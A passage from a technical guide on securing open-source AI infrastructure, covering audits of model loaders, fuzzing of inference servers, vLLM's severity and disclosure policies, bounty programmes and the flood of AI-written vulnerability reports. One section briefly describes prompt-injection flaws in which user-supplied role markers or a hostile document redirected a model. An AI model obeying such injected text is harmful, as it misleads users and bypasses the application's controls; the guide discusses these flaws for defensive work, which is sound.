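The consultants returned in April and marked nine of the ten problems as resolved. For the problem in the conversion script, Hugging Face had only added a warning. Dahlgren and colleagues had left that problem's severity undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own machines. Nine months after the final report, HiddenLayer showed that a hostile model could take over Hugging Face's conversion service through the same kind of unrestricted loading, though it isn't certain that the service used that script. Even so, anyone closing a finding with a warning should first check where else the code runs.

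EleutherAI announced that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This is accurate for the safetensors loader, but the announcement doesn't mention the script in the same repository. Its title also calls the library "safe", which a week's work can't establish. The consultants warned against treating their list as complete.

### The ExecuTorch audit of 2026

ExecuTorch runs PyTorch models on phones and other small devices. Engineers from Trail of Bits audited it in January and February 2026. OSTIF organised the audit with support from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security fund. The engineers read and fuzzed the code, concentrating on how it reads model files, whether its C++ code uses memory safely, and whether it checks values from those files.

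Trail of Bits' *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (2026) lists 42 findings: eight of high severity, 14 medium, 19 low and one undetermined. It describes several kinds of mistake that maintainers of other loaders could search for.

Integer overflow occurs when a calculated size is too large for the space that holds it. In 32-bit arithmetic, 65,536 × 65,536 gives 0. If a file declares a tensor of that shape, a program may reserve almost no memory and then write the tensor's values past the end of that memory. Several overflows in ExecuTorch let a malicious file cause such writes, which an attacker might have been able to use to run code. The fix is to check that the result of every multiplication or addition fits before using it, including in processor-specific code.

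Some components also used values from the file without checking them. ExecuTorch stores its models with FlatBuffers, a format that programs can read without unpacking it first, and a build option could turn off validation of that data. XNNPACK, one of the backends that execute a model's operations, had no validation at all. A reviewer should list every component that reads the file directly and every build option that removes a check.

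Elsewhere the check existed but its comparison was reversed, so it accepted buffers that were too small. Reviewers can easily miss this because the line looks like a bounds check. Testing with buffers one byte too short, exactly the right size and one byte larger than required would expose the error.

Safetensors had overflows and missing size checks too, but it is written in Rust, which normally stops a program that tries to read outside a block of memory. A C++ program may keep running, so much the same mistake can cause a crash in a Rust library and remote code execution in a C++ one. Maintainers of C++ loaders should therefore rank it as more serious.

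The final report, which includes a review of the fixes, is dated June, about four months after the testing. OSTIF reports that the maintainers worked with the auditors to resolve the findings and tells users to install the latest release, but its summary doesn't give the number of findings fixed. The auditors also recommended a complete review of the project's components, because their limited audit had mostly found data-validation problems.

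### What each method can find

| Method | Finds well | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Known patterns, even in code that rarely runs | Design mistakes; whether an attacker can reach the line |
| Fuzzing | Crashes and hangs, with an input that reproduces them | Conditions its inputs never create; errors it has no way to recognise |
| Manual review | Wrong assumptions and checks in the wrong place | Rare timing problems; code the reviewer has no time to read |

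A search for `recv_pyobj()`, the function that unpickles ZeroMQ messages, would have found the original ShadowMQ flaw in Llama Stack. A function-name search wouldn't have found the Diffusers flaws, where the permission check existed but ran too early. To find those, someone had to follow the program from the check to the import.

The safetensors audit gives a rough idea of how much automated tools find. Dahlgren and colleagues link three of their ten findings to these tools, which reported weak tests, a function that could crash, and loosely specified dependencies. The missing size check and the overflow were not among those three, even though the project already had fuzz tests for its loading code. An ordinary fuzzer looks for crashes, so it would miss a file with a second model attached, which loads without crashing.

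Property testing helps find silent errors like this. The developer states a rule that should always hold, and the tool generates inputs to try to break it. The consultants' rule was that saving tensors and loading them again must return the same tensors. Another useful rule would be that adding a byte to a valid file must make it invalid.

Even a short manual review can be useful. Korczynski and Korczynski spent four hours on each of the 25 projects they reviewed and found ten vulnerabilities specific to AI software. One application joined users' messages into a single text, with markers to show who had written each part, but didn't remove those markers from what users typed. A user could therefore write a message that the model read as a system instruction. In another application, a hostile document could make the model give harmful health advice. The reviewers found this problem by asking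 what an attacker who supplied a document could do. They couldn't point to a faulty line of code.

The same reviewers added fuzzing to a different kind of project, one written in a language that doesn't prevent memory errors. Fuzzing has since found nearly 50 bugs there, at least ten of them relevant to security.

### Suspicious patterns and exploitable flaws

Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL on the custom Python code in model repositories. CodeQL turns the program into a database and can follow a value from one function to another. The table gives, for each tool, the share of repositories with custom code in which it reported something.

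| Hub | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| OpenCSG | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| ModelScope | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| PyTorch Hub (26 repositories) | 46.2% | 38.5% | 0% |
| OpenMMLab (16 repositories) | 75.0% | 12.5% | 0% |

Of the three large hubs, OpenCSG looks worst in Bandit's results, ModelScope in Semgrep's, and Hugging Face, by a small margin, in CodeQL's. These differences suggest that the percentages depend heavily on each tool's rules, so they are poor measures of how dangerous a hub is.

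More than 98% of CodeQL's warnings on Hugging Face were of one type, "timing attack against secret". A program that compares passwords character by character may take slightly longer when more of the guess is right, and an attacker can measure the difference. Siddiq and colleagues interpret these 34,132 warnings as a sign of poor security habits, though they accept that many may not be exploitable. False positives seem at least as likely an explanation, since the rule may misclassify a model's text tokens as secrets, as Bandit's password rule probably does. Excluding these warnings leaves about 530 across the whole hub, few enough for people to read.

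The researchers call such patterns security smells, meaning signs of a possible weakness that may or may not be exploitable. They cite an earlier measurement in which about 91% of Bandit's warnings were correct. A warning about a harmless `assert` counts as correct, so this figure doesn't show how many warnings point to exploitable weaknesses.

To decide whether a warning matters, a maintainer can trace where the data on the flagged line comes from and work out what an attacker would gain by controlling it. Custom model code is an unusual case because once `trust_remote_code` is on, its author can already do anything the user can and doesn't need a subtle flaw. A call to `eval` in that code becomes a vulnerability when someone else's data can reach it, such as a chat request to a server that runs the model. If the maintainer dismisses a warning, a one-line comment giving the reason will save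 the next reviewer from repeating the work.

Maintainers can also write rules to detect mistakes they have made before. The safetensors consultants wrote Semgrep rules for specific errors, including a reversed comparison before a subtraction. The reversed check in ExecuTorch is a similar error.

### Fuzzing an inference server

An inference server is hard to fuzz with single inputs because many of its failures depend on several requests arriving close together. The server processes requests in batches to save time. It keeps intermediate results in a key-value cache and can reuse them when two prompts begin with the same text. A bug in batching or cache reuse can let one user's request affect another's.

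*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzer, GRIEF. Its input is a trace, a timed list of events such as sending a request, cancelling it or disconnecting.

1. GRIEF generates a trace with artificial prompts, so that it controls which requests share an opening and which should be identical.
2. It changes the trace by moving events in time, adding or removing them, or joining parts of two traces. It may, for instance, combine one trace that fills the cache with another that puts the server under pressure.
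3. It runs the trace on a live server and records response times, errors, answers and cache activity. These measurements help it choose which traces to develop further.
4. It replays any suspicious trace under controlled conditions to see whether the problem is real.

Crashes are easy to recognise, but a wrong answer is harder because small numerical differences can change a model's output even when the server works correctly. GRIEF finds the first token at which the original answer and the replay differ. It then uses the probabilities from the replay to calculate

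Δ = log P(token in the replay) − log P(token in the original answer)

GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near tie if the original token is among the most likely candidates and Δ is below a set limit. If the two tokens have probabilities of 51% and 49%, Δ is only 0.04. If the replay gives its own token 95% and the original token 0.1%, Δ is almost 7, and something other than chance probably changed the answer.

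The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang with a small Qwen model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. The servers' developers confirmed ten, and two had received CVEs when the paper appeared. The paper's breakdown by type accounts for only 13:

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted cache or mixing between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 |
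| One client slows the others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One of the cache flaws, CVE-2026-7141, made the server give fluent but wrong answers to maths problems when another client's request arrived at the wrong moment. Zhao and colleagues describe one symptom as a value copied from the other request. But when they replaced the interfering prompt with unrelated text, the affected answers stayed the same. An attacker could apparently spoil an answer but not control its content, and this test gives little reason to think the flaw exposes other users' text.

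In a test of a vLLM flaw, eight ordinary clients shared a server with one attacker, who never had more than one request in progress. Normally, half of the ordinary requests received their first token within 12.1 milliseconds. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 requests received one at all. The server reported no error and recovered when the attack stopped.

The SGLang crash required a combination of 53 events, each valid on its own. GRIEF found it in about two minutes. The server processed more requests normally before it failed, so its logs were misleading about the cause, but replaying the saved trace reproduced the crash in about ten seconds. A maintainer who receives such a trace can keep it as a test after fixing the bug.

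These short runs on a small model can't show how many similar flaws remain, but the seven confirmed isolation failures are strong evidence that testing one request at a time isn't enough for a server with several users.

### What AI tools find

AI tools can now search far more code than human reviewers can. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures, as of June, for its Mythos model's scan of more than a thousand open-source projects.

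| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 |
| Findings that Anthropic estimated to be high or critical | 6,202 |
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects |
| Vulnerabilities patched | 97 |

About 6% of the reported vulnerabilities had been patched. That share should have risen since, because many of the reports were recent and maintainers commonly get 90 days to fix a flaw before it is disclosed. The 23,019 findings had not all been confirmed as flaws. The public could check little of this because Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 entries.

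zkSecurity had better results with a narrower project. Its *AI meets Cryptography 1* reports that the company's AI tool found seven bugs in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library. All seven have been confirmed and fixed. One completely broke the access control in an encryption scheme. zkSecurity is developing the tool as an audit agent and has an interest in publishing its successes, but a maintainer can learn more from seven confirmed and fixed bugs than from a large number of unchecked findings.

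Neither set of results measures how well AI tools work specifically on AI libraries. Maintainers can run their own small test by giving a tool an old version of the project with a known flaw. Finding the flaw is weaker evidence if it was public when the model was trained, so an undisclosed flaw makes a better test. Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend giving tools focused context, such as the threat model, and measuring false alarms and the time people spend on them. They also warn that AI tools exaggerate the severity of flaws and can use up a project's budget on one task.

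### When discovery outruns repair

llama.cpp is a good example of a repair backlog in AI software. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* reports ten vulnerabilities in it. The company couldn't complete the disclosure process with the maintainers and obtained CVEs through another firm, VulnCheck. On 1 June 2026, five of the ten were still unpatched. Two of those five were use-after-free errors in the server, meaning that it keeps using memory it has already freed, and both had a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.1. Cyera published its own patches, but users couldn't get them from an official release until a maintainer accepted them.

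The Atlantic Council argues that finding and reporting vulnerabilities won't secure open source unless someone also looks after the health of the projects that have to fix them. It points to OpenSSF's Scorecard, which checks, among other things, how a project signs its releases, whether its maintainers come from several organisations and whether it uses automated security tools. It also notes that recent attacks have targeted maintainers' accounts and release systems, which searching for code flaws wouldn't protect.

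The Ada Logics review of 25 AI projects found that 20 had dependencies with known vulnerabilities, and five of those had at least 100 each. None of the 25 had consistently reviewed every pull request. Four were wholly or partly inactive, so a vulnerability report sent to them might have reached nobody.

Health checks can't replace a search for flaws, though, because a project can sign its releases and review every change and still have a reversed comparison in its parser. Searching less wouldn't make users safer, because attackers can use the same tools. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic's model turned recently disclosed Firefox and Windows flaws into working attacks within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. Users are therefore now in more danger between the disclosure of a flaw and their upgrade.

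Suppose two volunteers each have five hours a week, and every confirmed flaw takes eight hours to reproduce, repair and test. If a scan leads to 30 confirmed flaws, dealing with them will take all of the volunteers' time for 24 weeks. They would do better to scan one exposed component, fix the important flaws there and then scan the next. A funder who pays for the full scan should also pay for the 240 hours of work that follow it.

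### A minimum programme and a fuller one

Two volunteers can keep up the following without outside money:

- Write a one-page threat model and update it when the project gains a new input. Aniszczyk and colleagues suggest four questions: what the project is building, how someone could break it, what the maintainers will do about that, and how well they did.
- Run a static analyser and a dependency checker on every pull request. Start with a few serious patterns, such as pickle, `eval` and shell commands, and block only new warnings until there is time to clear the old ones.
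- Test the loader with broken files, including a short one, one with extra data, one with an impossible size and one with duplicate names.
- Add a fuzz test if the project parses files in C or C++, and run it every night. Google's OSS-Fuzz runs continuous fuzzing for critical open-source projects.
- Before each major release, spend four hours reading the code behind one row of the threat model. The maintainer who didn't write it should do the reading.
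- Keep a private list of confirmed flaws with dates, and clear the serious ones before starting another broad scan.

A funded project should do all of this and also commission an external audit, ideally before its first stable release and again after a major change to its parser or network code. The contract should include a review of the fixes, and the budget should cover the maintainers' repair time as well as the auditors' fees. Each audit can cover code that the previous one left out.

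Developers of an inference server should fuzz it with overlapping requests from several clients and replay the saved traces before every release. Someone on the team should have paid time to sort the warnings from CodeQL and AI tools. The project can also publish how long it takes to release a fix after confirming a flaw. Users learn more from this than from the number of flaws found.

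## Receiving and judging vulnerability reports

Unlike an audit, an outside report can arrive at any time, so a project needs a private reporting channel and written rules for judging reports before the first one arrives. Someone who finds a flaw and doesn't know whom to tell may post the details in the public issue tracker, where attackers can read them before a fix exists. If maintainers don't answer a private report, its details may become public anyway, as they did with SGLang.

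### Setting up a private channel

Reporters usually start with a file named `SECURITY.md` in the project's repository, which links to a private form. On GitHub, an administrator has to turn the form on in the repository's settings. Each submission opens a draft advisory that only the reporter and the people handling security can see. They can discuss the flaw there, invite an expert and prepare the fix.

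In *Vulnerability Management*, the project behind the inference server vLLM directs people to report vulnerabilities through GitHub's private form. A vulnerability management team judges each report, works with the reporter and the maintainers of the affected code, and drafts the advisory. The project names four team members whom people can contact directly about urgent issues. It also has a public chat channel for security questions, but asks people not to disclose vulnerabilities there.

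vLLM doesn't promise a response time, and other projects should. Two volunteers might promise an acknowledgement within a week and a first verdict within three weeks, with someone to cover for holidays. Companies that build products on the project need an answer too. Aniszczyk and colleagues note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets manufacturers tight deadlines for reporting and repairing flaws. They expect some manufacturers to make their own copies of projects whose maintainers can't keep up.

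The policy should also tell reporters what evidence to send. RAPIDS, NVIDIA's collection of data-science libraries, requires a reproducible example and a statement of the impact, including the affected versions. It also asks whether the reporter would like to write the fix. A policy for a model loader or an inference server could ask for:

- the exact version, the settings and, if a model is involved, its revision
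- the smallest example that reproduces the problem, sent privately
- what the attacker needs beforehand, such as an account, access to a port or a user who loads a file
- what the attacker gains
- whether a person has reproduced the problem, and whether AI tools helped to find it or write it up
- a proposed patch and a test, if the reporter can provide them.

Vulnerability reports should not have to include a patch, since a user may find a serious flaw without knowing how to fix it. Reports on learned behaviour need different evidence, such as counts of how often the model fails with and without a suspected trigger.

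### How vLLM rates severity

vLLM's *Security Policy*, as copied in a fork of the project, sorts flaws into four categories. The official wording may have changed since the copy was made.

| Category | What belongs in it | Usual CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A remote attacker can run code or take over the system without privileges or anyone's help | 9.0 or more |
| High | Serious harm that depends on advanced conditions or some trust, such as code execution in a deployment across several machines | 7.0–8.9 |
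| Moderate | Denial of service or partial disruption, without code execution or a data breach | 4.0–6.9 |
| Low | Minor leaks, side channels, and flaws that need local or highly privileged access | Below 4.0 |

The team may warn some organisations before a release about vulnerabilities in all but the lowest category. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) initially limited these warnings to distributors of open-source operating systems.

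The descriptions and the scores don't always agree, because CVSS follows a fixed formula. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the calculation is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss and 0 for none. The other four variables describe where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. Conditions that make an attack easier have higher values. For example, AV is 0.85 if the attack works over any network and 0.62 if the attacker must be on the same local network.

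Three published vLLM flaws show the effect:

| Flaw | Attacker's starting point | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An oversized request header exhausts memory | Any network, no account | 3.89 | 3.60 | 7.5 |
| Model code runs although the user refused it | Any network, no account, but a user must load the model | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 |
| One machine in a cluster can run code on another | Same network, low privileges | 2.07 | 5.87 | 8.0 |

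Any crash that an attacker can easily trigger over a network without authentication scores 7.5, even though the attacker can't read data or run code. In vLLM's severity categories, such a crash fits the description of "moderate" but falls in the score range for "high". A project that uses both descriptions and score ranges should decide in advance which takes priority.

### Three reports about the same server

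Suppose vLLM's team receives three reports in one week, each with a working example. The team would judge them against *Security*, the project's guide to its security assumptions.

| Invented report | Relevant assumption | Answer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short request without a key crashes a default installation | Strangers may be able to reach the API port | Accept; moderate by description, 7.5 by score | The request uses a control endpoint that operators should have blocked |
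| A model's Python code steals files after the user turned on `trust_remote_code` | The user has agreed to run that code | Decline; report the model to the hub | The code also runs with the setting off |
| Someone who reaches a port for messages between machines can run code | Operators must isolate internal ports | Normally decline, with a link to the guide | vLLM exposes the port despite a setting meant to keep it private |

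The first report is a vulnerability because vLLM advises operators to block every incoming connection except those to the API port, and nothing in the guide tells them to keep strangers away from that port. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2021* (2026) describes a close precedent, the oversized header, which a single unauthenticated request could deliver. The flaw affected every version from 0.1.0 until vLLM's maintainers fixed it in 0.10.1.1.

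If the reporter had stopped the server by calling `/pause`, the team could instead fairly close the report as documented behaviour, even though users would suffer the same interruption. vLLM documents that its `--api-key` option protects only certain addresses, mainly those beginning with `/v1`. It doesn't protect `/pause` or `/update_weights`, which can change the model's weights. Operators are supposed to put another server in front of vLLM that passes on only the requests they want to allow. But people may easily assume from the name `--api-key` that the option protects the whole server, so the team should still consider extending it.

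The second report describes `trust_remote_code` working as intended, and no patch to vLLM could separate harmful model code from useful code. The reporter has still found something important, so the team should help them reach the hub's operator.

Before closing the report, someone should repeat the test with `trust_remote_code` off. Running a model's code after the user has refused it is a vulnerability, and vLLM has done this twice. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) covers two vLLM model files that hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True`, which overrode a user's explicit refusal. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* covers a flaw in how vLLM identified a model's architecture. It followed every `auto_map` entry in the configuration and ran the Python code each one named, without checking the setting.

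The third report is the hardest to judge. The vLLM team tells operators that all communication between machines is insecure by default and that they must put those machines on an isolated network. An attacker who can reach the port has therefore passed a barrier the operator was responsible for. But the severity policy lists code execution in multi-machine deployments as an example of a high-severity flaw, so the team evidently doesn't reject every such report.

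vLLM's past decisions also vary. The maintainers declined to fix the cluster flaw in the old V0 engine, although it received a CVE and, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), a score of 8.0. OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025) gives the maximum score of 10.0 to a flaw in vLLM's optional connection to Mooncake, a system for moving cached data between machines. That code unpickled network messages and listened on every network interface. In CVE-2025-47277, an operator could specify a private address for the traffic, but the software still listened on every interface. The maintainers changed the code to use the chosen address.

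A workable rule is to decline a report if the attack works only when the operator has ignored the guide, and to accept it if the attack works against an operator who followed the guide. The Mooncake flaw falls between the two, since a firewall would have blocked the attack but the default setting made a firewall necessary. Maintainers should also make their warnings specific. Operators could take "insecure" to mean that someone might read the traffic, so if reaching the port is enough to run code, maintainers should state that in the guide.

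Some reports belong to another project. One report to vLLM described getting a Llama model to write malware, but the model had learned that behavior, so it wasn't a fault in the server. vLLM may still need to fix a flaw that depends on a model's answer. Ma and colleagues cite CVE-2025-9141, in which the vLLM code that reads a model's requests to use tools handled the model's text unsafely.

### Disputes over what counts as a vulnerability

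PyTorch's maintainers treat models as programs in their security policy and advise people to run untrusted ones in isolation, so they don't consider it a vulnerability when a full pickle load runs hostile code. They did issue a CVE when a file could run code despite `weights_only=True`, because they had offered that setting as protection. vLLM's policy refers readers to PyTorch's for advice on handling models. llama.cpp's maintainers also leave much of the decision to users. In Debian's copy of their policy, *SECURITY.md*, they write that a model's trustworthiness "is not binary" and recommend a sandbox for untrusted inputs.

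PyTorch applies the same reasoning to its features for running one job on several machines. According to vLLM's summary of PyTorch's guide, these features accept connections from anywhere, send messages unencrypted and, for speed, have no authorisation. The PyTorch team considers this intentional. However, vLLM uses the same features even on a single machine, where they can open a port on every network interface. An operator who has never set up a cluster may not know there is an internal port to isolate.

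Ray is the best-known example of maintainers and operators having different expectations. It is a framework from Anyscale for spreading Python programs over many machines, and vLLM can use it to run a model on a cluster. In 2023, security researchers reported that Ray's job interface, which accepts programs over the network and runs them, did so without authentication. The report became CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale fixed four other flaws disclosed at about the same time but disputed this one, and the CVE record includes its objection.

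Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run the code users submit, and that it had instructed users in the documentation to keep clusters inside a strictly controlled network. On that view, anyone who can reach the job interface is already trusted. The company didn't think organisations should rely on a password inside Ray for isolation, though it said it would later add authentication as an extra layer.

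In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using the interface for at least seven months to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency on other people's clusters. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay. It objected to the "disputed" label because many scanners omit disputed CVEs from their results. Operators who had exposed a cluster by mistake therefore received no warning from the scanners they relied on.

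Oligo described a second campaign in November 2025. That month, Ray 2.52 introduced token authentication, but operators had to turn it on themselves. vLLM's current guide still describes Ray's security model as letting anyone who can connect to a cluster run code on all its machines. vLLM therefore trusts every machine in the cluster equally and, by default, copies most environment variables, including any passwords stored in them, to every worker.

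Anyscale's position was consistent with its threat model, and a different label would not have closed a port already open to the internet. But the attacks are strong evidence that many operators hadn't seen or followed the warning, and the later release showed that authentication was feasible. A maintainer who declines a similar report can still make the service listen only on the local machine by default, or refuse to start on a public address without a key.

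Maintainers and reporters can also agree that a flaw exists but disagree about its severity. When two prompts begin with the same text, vLLM can reuse its cache, and the first token of the second answer arrives sooner. Someone sharing the server can guess how another person's prompt begins and check the guess by measuring the delay. vLLM's guide cites research that distinguished correct guesses from wrong ones with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, for openings only eight tokens long.

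vLLM's policy names side channels as an example of low severity. That is reasonable for a server with one user, but less so for a service that handles confidential prompts from competing companies. vLLM's remedy is an optional secret value, sent with each request, that limits sharing to requests with the same value. This costs some speed, because the server can reuse less of its work.

### huntr and paid reports

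The main bounty programme for open-source AI software has been huntr. The security company Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks bought in 2025, runs huntr and has paid the bounties, so maintainers don't have to fund them. Under its published process, huntr passes each report to the maintainers and gives them 31 days to respond. If they don't, huntr's staff judge the reports of high or critical severity. Reports on open-source code become public after 90 days unless the maintainers ask for more time.

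Maintainers should therefore check whether huntr lists their project, even if they never asked it to. vLLM directs reporters to GitHub, but huntr's *vllm-project / vllm* shows at least 33 reports filed there too. On 1 April 2026, huntr gave 13 days for a first response to a vLLM report and 21 days for a review. It offered $0 at every severity level, though it had earlier paid $1,500 for each of three critical vLLM flaws and $750 for a high-severity one. It isn't clear whether the $0 offer also applied to other projects.

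The results also changed:

| Result on huntr | Dated 2024 | Dated 2025 | Dated January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, with a CVE | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Duplicate | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Informative | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Spam | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Withdrawn or pending | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 21 |

There were 21 reports in three months of 2026, almost twice as many as in the previous two years combined, but only one had led to a CVE. A team that judged all 21 would have had to read a lot to confirm one flaw, though the numbers are small and two of the reports had no verdict on their merits.

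At least eight of the 21 reports concerned addresses that vLLM's guide now lists as open to anyone who can reach the server. Reporters disagreed on how serious this was, and the verdicts were inconsistent too. Of three reports about `/scale_elastic_ep`, an address that can disrupt the service, one was marked "not applicable" and two were marked as duplicates and rated high. huntr's list doesn't include reasons for these labels. If maintainers link each verdict to a sentence in the threat model, later reporters can see that the question is settled.

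Paying for reports can also attract people who send them without checking them. For this reason, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying at the end of January 2026. A project can stop paying and still keep a well-run private reporting channel. Curl's maintainers moved theirs from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne within weeks without restoring payments.

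### What AI-written reports changed

Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) describes a test by the colour-management library's maintainer. He suspected that nobody was checking the reports before sending them to him, so he added a comment to a harmless part of the code, warning of a possible overflow. Other code had already checked the data, so the overflow couldn't happen. Within days, people sent him "high importance" reports about it, with no analysis or steps to reproduce it. Most didn't reply when he pointed out the mistake.

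The test suggests that the reporters' tools had taken the comment as evidence and that nobody had run the code. Asking for a reproducible example would have stopped these reports, but it wouldn't stop reports in which the example works but the result doesn't matter. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports many cloud-software projects, gives the example of a program that already needs full administrator rights. A report that this program can perform privileged actions is accurate but doesn't describe a vulnerability. Each such report can still take hours or days to evaluate.

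Duplicate reports have become more common because many people run the same tools on the same public code. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a dozen people finding one flaw at about the same time. Flaws found this way are also harder to keep secret. If several reporters independently found a flaw within a week, an attacker with the same tool could have found it too, so the maintainers have a reason to prioritize it.

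Outsiders often rated the severity of vulnerabilities too high even before AI tools. Aniszczyk and colleagues attribute this partly to exaggeration and partly to outsiders not knowing how people deploy the software or what protects it. Maintainers can use the reporter's account of the attack to work out the severity score themselves.

Few projects have published figures on the extra work. In August 2026, a maintainer of the JavaScript system Node.js wrote in *Triaging the AI Horde*, an issue of his newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, that he received 20 to 40 reports a week. Almost all were AI-written, and there were usually three to five duplicates as well. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that each report takes one to eight hours to review. At those rates, his share alone would take 20 to 320 hours a week, equivalent to between half a full-time job and eight full-time jobs.

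curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, measured quality as well as quantity. In July 2025, he reported that only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, and that about 20% looked like AI-generated junk. Most of the invalid reports were therefore not obviously the work of AI.

In a May 2026 guide, Aniszczyk and colleagues wrote that the quality of reports had improved markedly a few months into the year. They give no figures, and other accounts suggest that the improvement was uneven. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), published the same month, includes HackerOne's description of its efforts to filter out noise early. The test at Little CMS became public in June. CNCF reports that valuable findings, including attacks that combine several flaws, now arrive mixed with poor ones. This makes sorting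 harder than when maintainers could recognise junk by its style.

### Handling the queue

Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend that projects publish their reporting rules and threat model, including the configurations that users should avoid. This won't stop every irrelevant report, but it gives maintainers something to cite when they decline one. Their guide also considers it legitimate for volunteers to refuse all AI-generated reports. But such a ban is as hard to enforce as a rule about AI-written code, and some AI-generated reports describe real vulnerabilities. It is easier to enforce a requirement for proof that a person has reproduced the problem.

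Their advice to reporters follows from the same shortage of time. Reporters should learn the project's rules, describe one problem clearly, disclose any use of AI, and send a working example, a proposed patch and a test. They should keep the example private until a fix is available, since an attacker could use it. They should also expect to share the credit if someone else found the flaw first.

For two volunteers with ten hours a week between them, the order of the work matters:

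1. Acknowledge the report and check that it contains the required evidence. If something is missing, ask once and set a date for closing the report.
2. Search a private list of earlier reports by affected function and cause. Titles are less useful, because two people rarely describe a flaw in the same words.
3. Run the example on the latest release with default settings. Use an isolated machine without passwords, because the example is a stranger's code.
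4. Compare what the attacker needs with the threat model. If the threat model doesn't cover the case, decide it now and write the decision down.
5. Calculate the severity and reply with the reason. For a declined report, link to the relevant part of the documentation and let the reporter respond once with new evidence.

Aniszczyk and colleagues suggest that language models could help sort reports and find duplicates. The choice of model matters because the reports describe unpublished flaws. The guide warns that data sent to a public service may leak or be used for training, whereas an open model on the project's own hardware keeps the reports private. A person should still read any report that the model marks for rejection, at least until the maintainers have tested the model on old reports whose outcomes they know.

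## Fixing a flaw and getting the fix to users

Once maintainers confirm a report, they have to fix the code without alerting attackers. They then have to get the fix to users, some of whom don't know they run the software.

### From a confirmed report to a release

1. Reproduce the flaw on the latest release, then on older ones to find the first affected version. Maintainers who test only the latest release can't tell other users whether they are at risk.
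2. Find the root cause by following the reporter's input to the first line that handles it wrongly. The usual error is to block that one input and leave the faulty line alone, so a slightly different input still works.
3. Search the rest of the code for the same mistake. People tend to stop at the file named in the report.
4. Write the repair in private. GitHub can create a temporary private copy of the repository from a draft advisory. Automated tests don't run there, so someone has to run them by hand. A public pull request titled "fix crash from crafted image" shows attackers where to look before anyone can upgrade.
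5. Add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and another that checks normal use. Maintainers often write the test after the repair and never run it on the old version, so they don't know whether it detects the flaw.
6. Release the repair in a small update. If it arrives with hundreds of other changes, operators may need weeks to test the new version and will put off installing it.
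7. Publish the advisory with the affected versions, the fixed version, the conditions for an attack and any workaround. Errors in the version range are common and do lasting harm, because scanning tools rely on it.
8. Notify downstream projects, including forks, vendors and people who build container images (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). Maintainers often assume that these people read every advisory.

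Some projects publish the advisory with the fixed release, while others wait, as Diffusers did for a week. Waiting gives users time to upgrade before the details appear. But the fix to an open-source project is already public, and an attacker can work out the flaw by comparing the old and new code, so the wait should be short.

### One vLLM flaw in the public records

CVE-2025-62372 is a simple flaw in vLLM with an unusually full public record. It affected multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text. vLLM normally converts an image into embeddings, which are rows of numbers that the model can process. A client could also send its own embeddings.

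vLLM checked how many dimensions these embeddings had, but not the size of each dimension. Suppose a model expects rows of 4,096 numbers. A table with rows of 100 numbers also has two dimensions, so it passed the check. The engine then crashed when it tried to copy the rows into place. According to the advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *vLLM vulnerable to DoS with incorrect shape of multimodal embedding inputs* (2025), the flaw dated from version 0.5.5, which introduced image embeddings. A client could even crash a server whose model didn't support them.

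Red Hat, which sells products that include vLLM, had to follow the flaw through its own product line. The main dates were:

| Date (UTC) | Event | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | GitHub reserves the CVE number | Nothing public |
| 20 November, 21:23 | The advisory appears in GitHub's database | Cause, first affected version, workarounds, link to the code change |
| 21 November, 01:22 | The CVE record appears | A common identifier and an official version range |
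| 21 November, 02:01 | Red Hat opens a tracking entry | A vendor starts checking its own products |
| 21 November, 02:15 | NVD publishes its entry | A second severity score and, later, a machine-readable product list |
| 24 November | CISA adds its assessment | No known exploitation; hard to automate; partial impact |
| 15 December | Red Hat releases AI Inference Server 3.2.5 | An updated product for its customers |
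| 7 July 2026 | The Python package database adds an entry | A list of 33 affected releases |

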